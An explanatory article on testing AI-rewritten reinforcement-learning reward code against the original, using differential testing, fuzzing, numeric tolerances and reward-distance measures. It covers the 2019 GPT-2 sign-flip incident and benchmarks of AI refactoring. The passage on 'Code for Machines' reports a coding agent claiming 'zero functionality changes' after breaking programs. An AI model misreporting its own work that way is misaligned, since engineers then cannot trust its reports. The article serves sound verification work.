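# Testing AI-rewritten reward code against the original with generated inputs

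## What can go wrong when an AI rewrites reward code?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a program turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A simulated robot's policy turns joint positions and speeds into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into a reply. A rollout is one recorded run of the policy, with its states, actions and rewards. Training repeatedly produces rollouts, scores them and updates the policy.

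Reward code computes the scores used in training. The training algorithm has little other information about what the designers want, so a mistake in reward code changes the goal of training. Engineers now ask AI coding agents to port, simplify or speed up reward code, and they expect the rewrite to compute the same rewards as the original. A rewrite that computes different rewards can still run without crashing. A direct way to check is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare the rewards.

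### Two forms of reward code

In simulated tasks, reward code is usually a function that takes a state and an action and returns a number. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such functions for MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Each function receives the agent's observation, its action and a record of facts such as its position and what it is carrying. A typical bonus is 0.2 for first picking up the key. To give the bonus only once, the function sets a flag in a store that lasts for one attempt at the puzzle. A rewrite that loses the flag could give 0.2 on every step while the agent holds the key, or 20 over a hundred steps, and the agent would then get the most reward by holding the key for as long as it can. Wang and colleagues call continuous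 bonuses of this kind reward flooding, which was one of the two dominant faults in the functions that their model wrote in a single attempt.

For language models, reward code is often a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects an output. A maths verifier may compare the end of a solution with the known answer. A programming verifier may run the model's program against a set of tests and return 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Wrongly rejecting outputs and wrongly accepting them both harm training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a paper on training models for maths and programming, includes experiments with faulty tests that rejected correct programs and with weak tests that accepted incorrect ones. Training either settled early on a poor policy or collapsed. In the run with weak tests, accuracy on the test set dropped suddenly partway through. Those faults were in the test cases,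 but a rewrite that compares answers a little more loosely or strictly than the original would introduce the same two errors.

### Why engineers have AI rewrite it

The most pressing reason to rewrite reward code is speed. Simulation takes 50–90% of the running time in typical reinforcement learning, according to *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026), and the simulator computes the reward at every step. Moving that work onto a graphics processor (GPU) removes most of the delay. People used to spend months on such a port, but Karten and colleagues had coding agents translate whole simulators using one generic prompt.

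A port of this kind is rarely a line-by-line copy, and each difference can change the reward. In JAX, a common Python framework for GPU code, compiled code can't use an ordinary "if" statement to branch on a computed value, so the agent has to restructure every conditional bonus. JAX also uses 32-bit numbers by default, while NumPy, the usual Python library, uses 64-bit ones.

Another reason to rewrite reward code is to simplify it. Programmers call this refactoring, which means restructuring code to improve its internal quality without changing its behaviour. Language models make refactoring easy, but the results may not have been checked well enough. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly judged them by speed, complexity and number of lines, and that a rewrite that passes the existing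 tests may still behave differently from the original.

Reward code also has to be adapted when an interface changes, such as when a new version of a simulator or training library supplies the same information under other names or in another format. Wang and colleagues found that misreading the interface was the other dominant fault in newly written reward functions. An AI adapting an old function to a new interface can make the same mistake, with the added risk that the old function's logic looks as if it still applies.

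### Why a wrong reward is harder to notice than a crash

A wrong reward is harder to notice than a crash, because a crash stops the run with an error message, while the training algorithm accepts any number as a reward. Wang and colleagues ran each generated function on dummy inputs before training and asked the model for another attempt if the function raised an error. This check catches code that crashes, but not a function that returns 0.2 where it should return 0.

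The same bug can raise an error in one version of the software and go unnoticed in another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes a bug in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. It affected the mask that selects which parts of a text count towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Some versions of TRL stop with an error. In others, the mask is all zeros and the run continues, perhaps with a plausible loss curve, while the model learns nothing. This bug was not in reward code, but reward code can fail in the same way.

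*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes another case from TRL, in which the library calculated its gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the model) wrongly throughout the affected runs. The loss fell and the model appeared to improve, so the training curves did not reveal the error. It surfaced only when a contributor compared the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model.

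The difficulty is worse for reward code, because the changed program also produces the reward curve that engineers watch. If the new code rewards the wrong behavior and the policy learns that behavior, the reported reward goes up. An independent measure of success can reveal the mismatch. For example, Wang and colleagues raised a warning whenever the mean reward was above 0.5 and the agent solved fewer than 20% of its puzzles. Many tasks have no such measure, or only one that takes too many resources to run during training.

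The faulty line can also look reasonable. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes a treasure-hunting game in which the experimenters planted a fault by cutting the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5. The program still runs as written, but the agent now has reason to stay at nearby small treasures. Another planted fault clips rewards to a limited range, which removes the difference between large and small treasures. Clipping is widely used, and an AI asked to tidy up a reward function could easily add it as an improvement.

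A verifier can fail silently by returning a score when the check itself did not run properly. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, lists cases where the software project under test had not built completely. The fix was to stop immediately and report the failed setup instead of passing it on as zero reward. A rewrite can remove that protection by catching every error and returning 0, which shortens the code but penalizes the policy for faults unrelated to its answers.

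### The 2019 sign flip

The best-known case of a rewrite reversing a reward happened at OpenAI. People made the error, years before AI coding agents were in use, but it shows that a small change can have a large effect.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a chosen style. For one task, they wanted positive, happy continuations. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations at a time, and the researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what labellers would like. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 to raise the reward model's score.

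A policy that pursues such a score without restraint drifts into nonsense, since the reward model has only learned to judge ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a run without restraint, and they contain strings such as "easily easily easily!". To prevent this they added a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt *x* and a continuation *y*, the full reward was

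R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained gives the continuation, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy produces text to which the starting model gives a very low probability, the logarithm is large and the reward falls. The labellers judged style, while the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

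Then one of the team's refactors flipped the sign of the reward. They wrote that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text that was as negative as possible. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, so the model soon produced only that, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out once the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account and calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

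Why two flips should preserve fluency is not obvious. Reversing both terms of the formula gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the policy for moving away from natural language. The account only works if the flips were nested. Suppose the refactor turned the penalty into a bonus, r + β log(π/ρ), and also reversed the total. The result is

−r − β · log(π/ρ)

The penalty has changed sign twice, so it is still a penalty, but the score has changed sign only once. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an explanatory video by Writer, reconstructs the incident this way and suggests that the cause was a single deleted minus sign in a value the code used in both places. OpenAI never published the exact details, so the reconstruction is plausible but unconfirmed.

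The formula for the best attainable policy is consistent with this account. With the correct reward, the ideal policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r/β), so it favors high-scoring text that the starting model would plausibly write. With the nested flip, the exponent becomes −r/β, and the policy still favors plausible text but shifts the weight towards the lowest scores. If the sign had flipped only on the total, the best policy would have put all its weight on a low-scoring continuation that was extremely improbable under the starting model, and the output would have been gibberish.

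Running the old and new code on the same inputs could have exposed the bug before training began. In the reconstruction, the two formulas differ by 2r, so they agree only when the score r is zero. For a continuation with r = 1, a log ratio of 4 and β = 0.1, the original returns 0.6 and the refactored version returns −1.4. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the starting model, so gaps of this size would have been typical, and a handful of samples would have been enough to reveal the bug.

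That holds if the flip was inside the function being compared. If it was in the later code that passes the reward to the training algorithm, the two scoring functions would have matched exactly and the run would still have gone wrong. It is therefore safest to compare the final number passed to the training algorithm.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, which was to let any labeller stop a training run. They modelled it on the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt the assembly line. Logging the reward's components separately also helps. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the score, the penalty and the combined reward as three logged quantities. If the sign were flipped after the score was logged, the logged score would fall while the total rose. But these measures work only once training has started, and only if someone is watching.

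### Where the expected answer comes from

Testing a program on new inputs requires an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program's behaviour is correct for a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the challenge of making this distinction in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. For reward code, working out the right answer by hand is slow, and it may be close to impossible for a strange state in the middle of a simulation. A rewrite is easier to check because it is meant to behave like the original, so the original supplies the expected answer for any input it can run on.

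Differential testing makes use of this by running two programs on the same inputs and reporting every input on which their outputs differ. McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software*, drawing on work on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. The tester generates programs mechanically, feeds each one to several compilers and investigates any disagreement. One compiler, for instance, rejected the legal expression 1==1==1. McKeeman argued that the method uses computer time in place of human effort, and that if millions of tests take almost no effort to run, even a rare difference is worth waiting for. He also saw a use for it when a new implementation replaces old software and identical behaviour matters. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, reports that engineers at Google apply the method to successive versions of the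 same system.

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced it for the programming language Haskell in *QuickCheck*. In one of their examples, reversing two joined lists should give the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. When they wrote the rule with the lists in the wrong order, the tool found a counterexample on its first attempt, the lists [2] and [-2, 1]. "The rewrite returns what the original returns" is also such a rule, and Claessen and Hughes mention an older version of a program as a possible oracle. They also describe how Andy Gill, a QuickCheck user, wrote a text-formatting library in Haskell, translated it to Java, and used QuickCheck's generated inputs to check the Java version against the Haskell versions.

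Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated or mutated inputs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) traces its experiment to a thunderstorm, when rain added stray characters to a telephone connection and crashed ordinary programs. Miller made this a student project in autumn 1988. The team sent streams of random characters to 88 standard programs and crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of those they tried on each version of UNIX. Later fuzzers became coverage-guided, meaning that they keep and mutate inputs that make the program run code it had not run before. Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct. A reward function with its sign reversed would pass that test, so a fuzzer for rewritten reward code also needs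 to compare its output with the original's.

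## How often do AI rewrites change behaviour, and do existing tests notice?

Simantika Bhattacharjee Dristi and Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia, who wrote *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often AI rewrites change a program's behaviour. They had six language models rewrite working Python programs, then ran each rewrite and its original on the same generated inputs. The 364 programs were reference solutions from three standard sets of programming exercises, with 164 single functions from HumanEval, 100 single functions from MBPP and 100 whole programs from APPS. They asked each model once to make each program faster and once to make it simpler, which gave 4,368 rewrites. Both prompts told the model to return the original unchanged if it could not safely improve it.

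The fuzzer also needed constraints on which inputs each program accepts. In earlier work, GPT-4 had inferred these and people had checked them. The fuzzer then produced 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each whole program. A rewrite counted as non-equivalent if any output differed.

Dristi and Dwyer analysed 3,538 of the rewrites, and 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original. The rate ranged from 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's coding model Codestral. It was higher for the whole programs in APPS (32%) than for the functions in HumanEval (22%).

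Optimisations and simplifications both changed behaviour about 26% of the time overall, but which was riskier depended on the model. On HumanEval, GPT-4o changed behaviour in 20% of its optimisations and 9% of its simplifications. On APPS, Olmo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so in 28% of its optimisations and 44% of its simplifications. An engineer who asks a model only to tidy up a reward function therefore can't assume that the request is low-risk.

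The exercises came with their own tests, and 202 of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites (about 22%) passed all of them. APPS has about 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three, yet the APPS tests missed slightly more of the faulty rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that the extra tests mostly rerun the same parts of the program.

Anyone deciding whether to accept a rewrite needs to know how often one that passes its tests is still wrong. If all the rewrites that matched their originals passed the tests, then 202 of 2,807 passing rewrites, or about 7%, behaved differently from their originals. Testing therefore cuts the risk of accepting a wrong rewrite from roughly one in four to one in fourteen. This is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is high for code that determines what a policy learns.

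### What these percentages mean

One mismatch proves that two programs are not equivalent, and anyone can confirm it by rerunning that input, but programs that agree on 2,000 inputs might still differ on another. The measured rates of non-equivalence are therefore lower bounds, as long as the generated inputs are valid. Binary search, for example, only works on sorted lists. Given an unsorted list, two correct versions may return different answers, which would make a harmless rewrite look faulty. The manual check of the constraints reduces this risk.

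The other 830 rewrites timed out or failed to compile, so Dristi and Dwyer removed them. An engineer would normally notice these failures. A 2026 survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, warns against presenting results for the remaining rewrites as results for every attempt. Of all 4,368 attempts, 21% ran but behaved differently from the original.

The programs were short exercises, not reward code, and the comparison covered only what each program returned or printed. Reward code may also keep information between calls, such as the flag for a one-time bonus, and comparing single calls could miss a mistake in how that information is kept. The models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current coding agent would do.

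### Current coding agents

The newest figures come from *FrontierRefactor*, a benchmark that Wang, Meng and colleagues published in October 2026. They gave six recent models 60 tasks to make existing code faster, with three attempts at each. The models worked as coding agents, so they could run commands and test their own work. Half the tasks kept the original programming language, and the other half required translating the code into Rust or Go, which usually run much faster than Python or JavaScript. Hidden checks then compared each rewrite with the original. A single mismatch meant failure, although decimal numbers could differ by about one part in a billion.

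Of the 1,080 attempts, 774 (72%) preserved behaviour on every check. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best at 80%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 at 79%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worst at 57%. The type of rewrite mattered more than the choice of model. Agents preserved behaviour in 86.5% of rewrites within the same language, but in only 57% of translations.

The smallest tasks, with a median of 48 lines, are probably closest in length to a simple reward function. On those, 80% of same-language rewrites and 64% of translations passed. Larger codebases did not consistently cause more trouble in these newer results, although Dristi and Dwyer had expected them to. Translations of medium-sized packages passed only 33% of the time, while translations of whole repositories passed 74%. The repository figure is uncertain because the benchmark included only three such translations.

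The failure rate includes programs that fail to build, so it does not measure how often rewrites silently change behaviour. But some failures were hard to detect. In one task, an agent sped up Python code for handling network addresses by replacing its arithmetic with operations on individual bits. The new version passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks. It failed the other three because it mishandled obscure rules about how networks divide their addresses. A smaller test suite could easily have missed these errors.

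These results show that current agents still often change behaviour when asked to preserve it. They can't be used to measure how much models have improved since GPT-4o, because the tasks and checks are different.

Cautious edits seem to be much safer. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that a Claude coding agent refactored 1,000 Python files with consistently conservative edits, and 955 still passed their tests. The agent sometimes claimed "zero functionality changes" when it had broken the program, so an agent's own summary is not good evidence that a rewrite is safe.

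In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) tested what happens when an agent restructures code more deeply. Their agent used a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to refactor 24,620 programming contest solutions without seeing the tests. It refactored each one once using its own judgment and once with a tool that pointed out structural problems. Without the tool, it mostly made small edits such as renaming variables, and 82% of its Python rewrites, 77% of its Java ones and 62% of its C++ ones passed the tests.

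With the tool, the agent split up functions far more often. This deeper restructuring lowered the pass rate in all three languages, most of all in Java, where it fell from 77% to 69%. A larger share of the failures were also programs that ran but gave wrong answers, which are harder to notice.

Moving code to a GPU requires especially deep restructuring. In *T2J-BENCH*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to port 63 machine-learning projects from PyTorch, a neural-network framework, to JAX. They scored each port from 0 to 1 by running it and comparing its results with the original's. A port written by the researchers scored 0.980, while the best standard agent, which used Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.676. That agent scored 0.927 on structure and interfaces but 0.670 on numerical agreement, which means many of its ports computed the wrong numbers despite being structured correctly.

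The benchmark covered three training methods, and every agent did worst on PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The best standard agent scored 0.597 on PPO and 0.807 on ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples. The gap suggests that reinforcement learning programs are especially hard to port faithfully, although it does not isolate errors in reward code.

Feng and colleagues also built a system that has the agent run the original and the port side by side while it works. With Claude Opus 5 in the same agent software, this raised the average score from 0.649 to 0.723. It also made further editing safer. When one agent received a second round to improve its 63 ports, 22 got worse without the side-by-side comparison and only two got worse with it.

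Some benchmarks report much lower scores for refactoring, but those scores don't measure how often behaviour changes. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the best model completed 41.2% of 170 large refactoring tasks. Failed attempts typically changed too few files, so much of the shortfall comes from unfinished work rather than changed behaviour.

### Reading the code or running it

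Another way to check a rewrite is to ask a language model whether the two versions are equivalent. This takes little setup, and the model can consider inputs that a fuzzer might never generate. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, compared three such judges with their own fuzzing tool on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. In half the pairs, the second program was the first with one small edit, and in the rest it was a separately written solution to the same problem. They also asked the judges for inputs on which the two programs would give different results, and ran the programs on those inputs to check.

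| Method | Non-equivalent pairs caught: one small edit | Non-equivalent pairs caught: separately written | Counterexamples that were real: separately written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 95% | 51% | 11% |
| DIFUZZI (fuzzing) | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The judges caught nearly every small edit but missed many differences between separately written programs. AI rewrites probably fall in between, with a light tidy-up closer to the small edits and a GPU port closer to a new program. DIFUZZI reports a difference only after running both programs, so its counterexamples were all real, but it missed 8% of the non-equivalent pairs in the harder group. The true miss rate could be higher because Dristi and Dwyer used finite test suites to decide which pairs were equivalent. The three judges were also weaker than the best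 models of late 2026.

Other studies have found that models can judge equivalence very well for short programs. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five mechanical changes to short Python programs, such as swapping plus and minus signs or renaming a variable. The best model correctly judged whether the original and changed programs were equivalent for 99.7% of pairs. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, was right for only 55%, because it called nearly every pair different.

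*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 226 real bugs from Java refactoring tools. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of them. But the programs averaged 11 lines, and 185 of the bugs stopped the program from compiling. Only the other 41 silently changed the program's behaviour, which is the kind of bug that matters most for reward code. Since every case contained a bug, the test also couldn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm.

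Reading the changed code can still find mistakes that do not cause an error. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, gave a model only the lines changed by Rope, a refactoring tool that does not use AI. The model helped them find 13 distinct bugs, and developers accepted 12 of the reports. In one case, Rope removed a custom method that converted text into a special type of object before adding it to a list. Python then used its built-in method of the same name, which added the plain text without causing an error. The model also produced false alarms, so its judgments needed checking.

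A model can also read two programs and suggest which inputs to run. In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for inputs on which two programs were likely to differ, then ran both programs on them. They tried this on 1,200 pairs from EquiBench, a benchmark that labels each pair as equivalent or not. Their system flagged 230 labels as wrong, and running the programs proved that 216 of them were.

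In one mislabelled pair, both versions added up the digits after the decimal point in a division. The original used exact long division, while the other converted a floating-point result to text. For the first 16 decimal places of 10 divided by 3, the correct sum is 48, because every digit is a 3. The floating-point version returned 50, because rounding changed the last digit to a 5. The same error in a rewritten maths verifier could cause it to reject a correct answer.

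Kachroo and colleagues also examined 331 AI-written bug fixes that had passed all of their projects' tests. The system flagged 109 as different from the developers' own fixes. Running the code confirmed 94 of these, or 28% of the 331, while another 14 of the predicted differences did not appear. The tests had missed the confirmed differences, though not all of them were errors, because a bug fix can reasonably differ from the developers' version. A predicted difference is therefore a good reason to try an input, but only running both versions can confirm it.

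## When do two reward functions count as the same?

Anyone comparing a rewrite with its original has to decide which differences matter. The strictest standard requires both programs to output identical bits. A looser one allows rewards to differ within a small tolerance. An even looser one allows any differences that leave the ranking of rollouts by return unchanged. A rollout's return is its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. The loosest standard requires only that both programs have the same optimal policy, meaning the policy with the highest expected return.

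The right test for sameness depends on what the engineer asked the AI to do. Requiring identical bits suits a refactor that leaves the arithmetic alone, such as renaming variables. It is too strict if the AI reorders a sum, because computers round after every addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A port to 32-bit numbers will rarely match the original's bits, so it needs a tolerance. A verifier that only accepts or rejects needs no tolerance, because the engineer can compare its verdicts exactly. A redesign changes the rewards on purpose, so the engineer can compare only the ranking of rollouts or the optimal policy.

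One way to compare rankings is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes as a check on hand-written rewards. It looks at pairs of rollouts. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Kendall's tau-b measures how closely a reward function's ranking of rollouts matches a reference ranking. It equals (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)), where P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X₀ is the number tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the reference. It ranges from −1 to 1. The reference usually comes from human preferences, but it can come from the original reward code instead. Suppose the original gives four rollouts returns of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the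 rewrite caps returns at 3. The two agree on the order of five of the six pairs, and the rewrite ties the sixth, so the coefficient is 5/√30, or about 0.91.

Matching the optimal policy is a weak requirement. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) describes an agent that can reach states A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent's reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, so the error doesn't show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state for the user.

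### Tolerance and precision

An absolute tolerance allows a fixed gap whatever the size of the reward, and a relative tolerance allows a fixed fraction of it. The isclose function in NumPy adds the two together. It treats a and b as equal if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|

where atol is 10⁻⁸ and rtol is 10⁻⁵ unless the programmer changes them. The formula treats b as the reference value, so the original's reward belongs there.

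These defaults are risky for very small rewards. According to the NumPy documentation, 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ count as close, although one is twice the other. Even a sign flip can pass, since 4 × 10⁻⁹ and −4 × 10⁻⁹ differ by less than 10⁻⁸. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out more generally in *STARC* that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close in value and still order policies in opposite ways. The defaults are also risky for very large rewards, because the allowance grows with the reward. At a reward of 10,000 it is about 0.1, so the comparison would not detect a missing bonus of 0.05.

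Precision limits how tight the tolerance can be. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, with a relative rounding error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. The FrontierRefactor benchmark's tolerance of about one part in a billion would reject most correct 32-bit ports. One part in 100,000 or in a million is a more reasonable starting point, but subtraction can produce errors larger than that. For example, a reward function might reward a walking robot for the change in its position at each step. At 1,000 metres from the start, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a step of 0.01 metres can be wrong by 0.6%. A failed comparison here is useful because it shows that the port has made the reward less precise.

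Small errors also add up over an episode. If a program adds a thousand rewards of 0.1 one at a time in 32-bit arithmetic, the total is about 99.99905 instead of 100. In 64-bit arithmetic, the total is off by about a trillionth. An error that always has the same sign grows in proportion to the episode's length, so 0.00001 per step becomes 0.01 after a thousand steps. It therefore helps to compare the episode total as well as each step, with a separate tolerance for each.

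A threshold can turn a tiny rounding error into a large difference in reward. Suppose a reward function adds a bonus of 1 if the distance to the goal is below 0.05, much like one of the test rewards that Gleave and colleagues use. At a distance of 0.0499999999, the 64-bit original adds the bonus but the 32-bit port doesn't. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.05 are about 0.0000000037 apart, so the distance and the threshold both round to 0.0500000007, and the distance is no longer below the threshold.

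Widening the tolerance doesn't help, because a tolerance wide enough to allow a missing bonus would allow almost any other difference too. The problem is rare when an agent moves continuously, since it will seldom stop within a billionth of the threshold, but an agent that moves in regular steps can land on the threshold often. With the agent at 0.3 and the goal at 0.25, 64-bit arithmetic makes the distance slightly less than 0.05 and 32-bit arithmetic makes it slightly more, so the 32-bit version doesn't give the bonus.

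Rounding the inputs to 32 bits before passing them to both versions removes some of these disagreements. In both examples above, the 64-bit original then withholds the bonus too. If the rounding happens inside the calculation, the tester can move the input by one 32-bit step and see whether the original's answer flips. If it does, the disagreement probably comes from rounding at a threshold, and the tester can list it separately.

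A reward function can return NaN ("not a number"), the result of floating-point operations such as dividing zero by zero. NaN never equals anything, including itself, and every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with it is false. A test that reports a fault when |a − b| is greater than the tolerance will therefore never report a rewrite that returns NaN. A test that passes only when |a − b| is within the tolerance does catch it, but also reports a fault when both versions return NaN. The NumPy function's equal_nan setting makes two NaNs count as equal, which is right for comparing two versions, although a NaN from the original is worth investigating separately.

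An exception counts as an outcome, so if the original raises an error on some input and the rewrite returns 0, the two functions differ. Porting code can easily create such cases. For example, plain Python raises an error when a program divides by zero, while JAX returns infinity or NaN and continues. A test should record the returned value or the type of error for each version and compare them. The error messages usually don't need to match.

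### Potential shaping

Some changes to the reward keep the optimal policy the same, whatever the environment. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive constant. This multiplies every return by that constant, so the same policy still has the highest return.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another, now known as potential shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, and adds this term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

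F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of each later reward. Designers use shaping to give the agent hints. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, a step towards the goal adds 1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 1.

Over a rollout, most of the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the γΦ(s₁) from the first. After T steps, only this remains:

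γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is the potential function. Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted sum of these terms is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). With γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as the rollout gets longer. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. If episodes end early, the potential of the final state has to be zero, or the leftover first term can make some endings more attractive than others. An AI rewriting a shaped reward could easily omit the code that sets this potential to zero.

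Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping and positive linear transformations are the only changes that are safe without more knowledge of the environment. Any other change can lead to a worse policy. Suppose an AI simplifies the distance hint so that it rewards steps towards the goal but no longer penalizes steps away. The agent can then collect reward forever by stepping back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to terms that don't come from a potential.

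### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Shaping and rescaling can give equivalent reward functions very different values. Researchers have built several distances that ignore these changes. Each one converts both reward functions to a standard form that removes shaping, then removes differences of scale and measures the remaining difference.

Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its standard form, which they call canonical, replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

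R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over them. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the first reward in the formula and every R(s, A, S′). Because the formula subtracts the average of R(s, A, S′), the two Φ(s) terms cancel. The other averages cancel γΦ(s′) and the remaining constants.

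EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so this step also normalises the rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The result depends on which transitions go into the correlation. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return is lost by optimising one reward function instead of the other, but only if the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. They built a reward function called Mirage to expose this weakness. It matches the true reward in a maze except near a decoy state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 on rollouts of a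 random policy and 0.00005 on rollouts of an expert, because neither often went near the decoy. On rollouts of a mixture of the two policies, the distance was 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

EPIC's averages pair states at random, so they include impossible moves, such as a robot jumping across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD to avoid most of them. Its formula has the same shape:

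R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

DARD uses a model of the environment to generate S′, a state that could follow s, and S″, a state that could follow s′. It then computes the same correlation distance as EPIC. The result therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the sampled transitions and actions.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a reward function that was correct for possible moves and returned random noise for impossible ones. In a task with bouncing balls, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.642, about as far as an unrelated function, while its DARD distance was 0. Policies trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. EPIC can therefore flag rewritten reward code for differences on inputs that the simulator never produces. DARD becomes sensitive to noise when time steps are short and the reward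 changes smoothly, because all nearby moves then earn almost the same reward.

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Its canonical form removes shaping and also ignores how an action's expected reward is divided among the states that might follow. One version is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a state that might follow action a, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. STARC divides the result by a measure of its overall size, so that scale no longer matters, and then measures the distance between the two normalised functions. It therefore depends on the environment's transitions, and the distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions put all policies in the same order.

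The guarantee concerns what happens if someone trains on the rewrite R₂ but cares about the original R₁. Suppose training replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that R₂ rates at least as highly. Writing J₁ for expected return under R₁ and d for the STARC distance, Skalse and colleagues proved that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

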